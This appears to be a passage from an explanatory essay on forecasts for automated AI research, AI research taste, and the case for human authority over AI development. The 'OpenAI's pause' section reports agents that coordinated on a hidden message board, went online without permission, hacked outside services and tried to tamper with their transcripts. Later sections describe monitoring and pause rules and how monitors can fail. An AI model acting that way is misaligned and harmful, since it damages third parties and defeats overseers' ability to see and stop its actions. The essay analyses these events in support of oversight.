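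Updating on a surprise like this is sensible, but METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the simulation had just failed badly for reasons its authors haven't settled. A date as precise as February 2027 therefore deserves little weight. The November change also makes TasteVal's effect on the forecast out of date, because Jaffe and Sherburn started from 2030.5, which came from the August settings.

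OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. By its own measurements, it met its previous target of an automated research intern by September 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 people could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so "completely autonomously" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*).

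At the other end, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate on November 27, 2026, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven burst that fits years of progress into months, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

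| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI alone to the best human researchers alone | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Jack Clark | An AI system builds its successor unaided | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

The forecasts are for different milestones, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. AI could work as a supervised researcher in 2028, and full automation could still not arrive until 2040.

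### What happens after full automation?

People could lose their advantage without runaway progress following. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then run away. A doubling from extra labour rules out the strictest views of chips as a bottleneck, but a chip shortage could still take effect a bit later, and some algorithms might only work at larger scales.

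Chan and colleagues present evidence on both sides. In three areas of AI research, past progress suggests that better AI would more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. If that held after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

But this depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If a result about the forum-thread filter can be trusted only when the trial model is a fixed fraction of the final model's size, each generation needs more chips to run the same number of trials. Chan and colleagues find that in that case an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible, based on the limited data available. If researchers learn to predict results at large scale from very small trials, the obstacle mostly disappears. Training data could also run short, since the supply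 of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace.

### Will taste follow coding?

AI improved at coding so quickly partly because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from each result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this kind of training is harder to use where success is unclear or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

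An experiment that takes ten minutes to score can give 144 results a day on one chip. But if a company needs six months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, it gets only two results a year, and those may be ambiguous.

METR's newest tests fit this explanation. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters more here, because designing an evaluation is ordinary AI research and requires deciding what is worth measuring. The agent at Meta that chose its own subject had the same weakness and built a benchmark that was far too easy. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and maths, where software can check the answers.

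There are also good reasons to expect AI to catch up on taste. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. AI companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste. If so, the rapid growth TasteVal measures is a by-product, and deliberate training could speed it up. Companies also have years of records showing which ideas worked, and training on such records has already made models better than experts at predicting from written descriptions which ideas will work.

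Large research decisions may break down into small ones. A model that is good at judging a hundred small trials has better evidence for choosing a research direction, even if nobody trained it to choose one. People would then keep an advantage mainly in decisions where the results from small trials are misleading, such as whether to commit a month of computing to a new architecture.

The evidence suggests that people will lose their advantage in some skills sooner than in others. They have probably already lost their lead in designing experiments on small problems with reliable scoring, and could lose it on larger ones within a year or two. They seem likely to keep their lead longer in choosing what to measure and which direction to take. That could mean one extra year or ten; no published trend measures those skills well enough to tell. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations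 useful, that would be a better warning that this lead is ending than another doubling of the time horizon.

### Reasons that don't depend on being better

Even if an AI system became better than anyone at OpenAI at choosing research, that wouldn't mean it should decide what OpenAI releases. Similarly, an economist may know better than most voters which tax would work, but still gets only one vote.

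One reason to keep people involved, even if they had no advantage over AI, is that they can be held responsible. If a release harms people, those people can demand an explanation from whoever approved it, a court can award damages, and a board can dismiss the approver. None of this works on an AI system. However, a company can be liable even if no employee approved each decision, so this argument supports having someone answerable at the top, but not requiring a signature on every training run. Whoever signs is only there to take the blame if they have no time to understand the decision and no power to refuse.

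Another reason is that some decisions belong to the people they affect. An agent might correctly predict that the forum threads will raise the maths score, but research skill can't settle whether the company may use them. That depends on the people who wrote them and on the law. The same applies, on a larger scale, to decisions about a model that could put people out of work or help criminals break into hospitals.

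OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It says the decision to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices". But OpenAI's researchers and executives are not elected, so human control of the company isn't the same as public control. Chan and colleagues ask whether governments should set conditions for scaling up automated research, such as adequate monitoring or limits on how fast capabilities may rise. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

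People also have reason to decide for themselves when they can't yet trust an AI adviser. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI system, one whose aims conflict with those of the people using it, could sabotage the development of its successors. Such a system might be an excellent researcher, which would make the problem worse because people would find it harder to fault its arguments for going ahead.

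### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 of its agents were working on hacking tests, each meant to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also attacked four other services and had worked together for months on a board OpenAI's staff didn't know existed.

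OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while researchers did smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

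Forlini notes that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. Its safety framework had committed it to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which Astra appeared to have done. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also temporarily stopped some of its training.

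OpenAI's staff didn't have to be better researchers than their agents to make this decision. They had to know the agents had broken into another company, recognize that this was unacceptable, and be able to stop the runs. For months before the attack, they didn't know the agents were working together, so they had no reason to use their authority to stop them.

### Stopping is easier than restarting

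OpenAI's new rules are meant to let people use the authority even when they don't understand what an agent is doing. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is in the most serious category, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

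Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, so an agent gains nothing by being too complicated to understand. A person also doesn't need to know whether an alarm is real, only whether the risk justifies the cost of stopping. Pausing is worthwhile when

chance that the alarm is real > cost of the pause / cost of ignoring a real alarm.

If a pause costs $2 million and ignoring a real break-in would cost $400 million, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real break-in is above 0.5%. The $400 million depends partly on how much harm to outsiders should count. That is a moral question, and being better at AI research doesn't entitle anyone to answer it.

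The rule still depends on AI systems to flag incidents. If they miss one, people won't know there is anything to decide. If they raise too many false alarms, people may give each one only a quick look and still treat it as "conclusively" decided.

Restarting a run requires much more judgement than stopping one, so human authority is weaker when the decision is to proceed. OpenAI's staff could stop a run because something had gone wrong, but to resume it they have to decide that the new safeguards are good enough for a more capable model. If they can't judge the evidence for that themselves, they have to rely on AI systems' assessments, keep the run on hold indefinitely, or go ahead without knowing.

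A veto also sacrifices more progress as AI speeds up research. If progress is twice as fast, a two-week pause gives up what used to be four weeks of progress, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says its new safeguards have already caused large costs and delays. Its monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Outside inspectors could help, since they don't lose money when a run stops. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. The inspectors would find the work just as hard to judge, and would need enough access to notice something like a hidden message board.

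Companies could also agree in advance on when to stop. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that in November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027. He said people's ability to understand and monitor the models might not keep up, and called on AI companies to set joint limits on development. Applying a fixed limit would be easier than judging every model afresh, because people would only have to check whether a model had crossed it. But they would still have to know enough about what models can do to set the limit well.
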